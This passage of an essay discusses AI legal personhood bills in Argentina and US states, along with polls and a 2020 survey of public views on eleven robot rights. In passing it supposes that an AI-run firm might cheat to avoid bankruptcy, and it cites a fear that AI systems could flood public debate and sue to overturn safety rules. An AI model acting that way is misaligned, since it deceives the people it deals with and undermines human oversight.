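Milei also noticed a tension in Harari's argument. Harari thinks an AI has no fear of punishment but would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei concludes that AI firms may well be more cautious than human ones. That is possible, though a firm that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might also cheat.

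A Senate committee took up the bill again in August, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said that month that they would amend it to require responsible humans, according to iProfesional. The bill was still in the Senate at that point, and its text could change.

Idaho's ban and Milei's bill are less opposed than they look. Idaho denies AI personhood but keeps it for companies, so an Idaho company could apparently let an AI run most of its business. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, thinks the ban conflicts with the personhood of such companies. This may be more a gap in the ban than a conflict, since only the company is a person. Ohio's bill would partly close the gap by keeping AI systems out of management.

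### One question or eleven

Poll questions about AI rights can be as broad as the bans. In a June 2026 poll of registered American voters, 77% said that AI should always be a tool under human control. Only 11% said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for "legal rights or personhood", according to Brakel. This is good evidence that the general idea is unpopular. But a voter who wants a law against tormenting robots, and doesn't want robots to own houses, has no obvious way to express both views.

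In an older survey, *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 Americans separately about each of eleven rights that robots or AI programs might have in future. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After answering, they read about legal personhood for about a minute and a half and answered again.

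The table gives the average answers on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The second column is a rough guide to the positions involved.

| Right | Main positions | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hold assets | Bundle | −0.98 | −0.66 |
| To life | Claim | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| To make contracts | Power | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| To sue and be sued | Power and liability | −0.83 | −0.55 |
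| To a nationality | Bundle | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| To payment for work | Claim | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| To choose an occupation | Liberty | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| To privacy | Claim or immunity | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| To copyright | Bundle | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| To free speech | Liberty and immunity | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Against cruel treatment | Claim | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Only the right against cruel treatment got a positive score, and it was close to neutral. The four least popular rights include all three that Salib and Goldstein would grant first. People also disliked the idea of robots having assets more than the idea of them having free speech. Brakel, by contrast, worries more about free speech, which he fears AI systems could use to flood public debate and sue to overturn safety rules.

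Answers rose by 0.41 on average among people who saw examples of non-human right-holders, such as companies and a river in New Zealand, but by only 0.13 among those who read that women, slaves and children had lacked rights that other people had. Lima and colleagues admit that their material leaned somewhat in favour of rights. Even so, no right went from a negative average to a positive one.

The wording also affected people's answers. They were noticeably more favourable to "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" than to a statement that robots should have a *right* to make contracts, and less willing to protect robots from cruelty when the statement contained the word "right". Lima and colleagues suggest that when the word is missing, people think of a new duty for humans instead of a right for a robot. The animal laws in Idaho and Utah similarly impose duties on people without making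 animals persons.

The right to life showed the opposite pattern. The statement that "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" was less popular than the versions that began with the robot. Perhaps this is because it sounds like an immunity with no exceptions, even for a dangerous robot, while a right to life could be a claim with exceptions for emergencies. If so, changing the wording also changed which right people were asked about.

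The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. But when the researchers repeated the survey with 164 people chosen to resemble the US population, the rights came out in a similar order. A later survey by De Graaf and colleagues, which Liebman quotes, found people more willing to give robots access to energy and updates than to give them votes or property.

We can't tell from these results whether Americans have turned against AI rights since 2020. The Mechanical Turk workers were imagining future machines, while the voters in 2026 had been living with chatbots for several years. We also can't compare the 11%, which is a share of voters, with an average score. But the same people gave different answers about different rights in the older survey, so a legislator shouldn't take the 11% as evidence that voters would oppose a law against cruelty to robots.

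Even eleven questions may be too few. The right "to sue and be sued" is two things, and someone who wants to be able to sue a robot for breaking his arm may not want the robot to be able to sue him.
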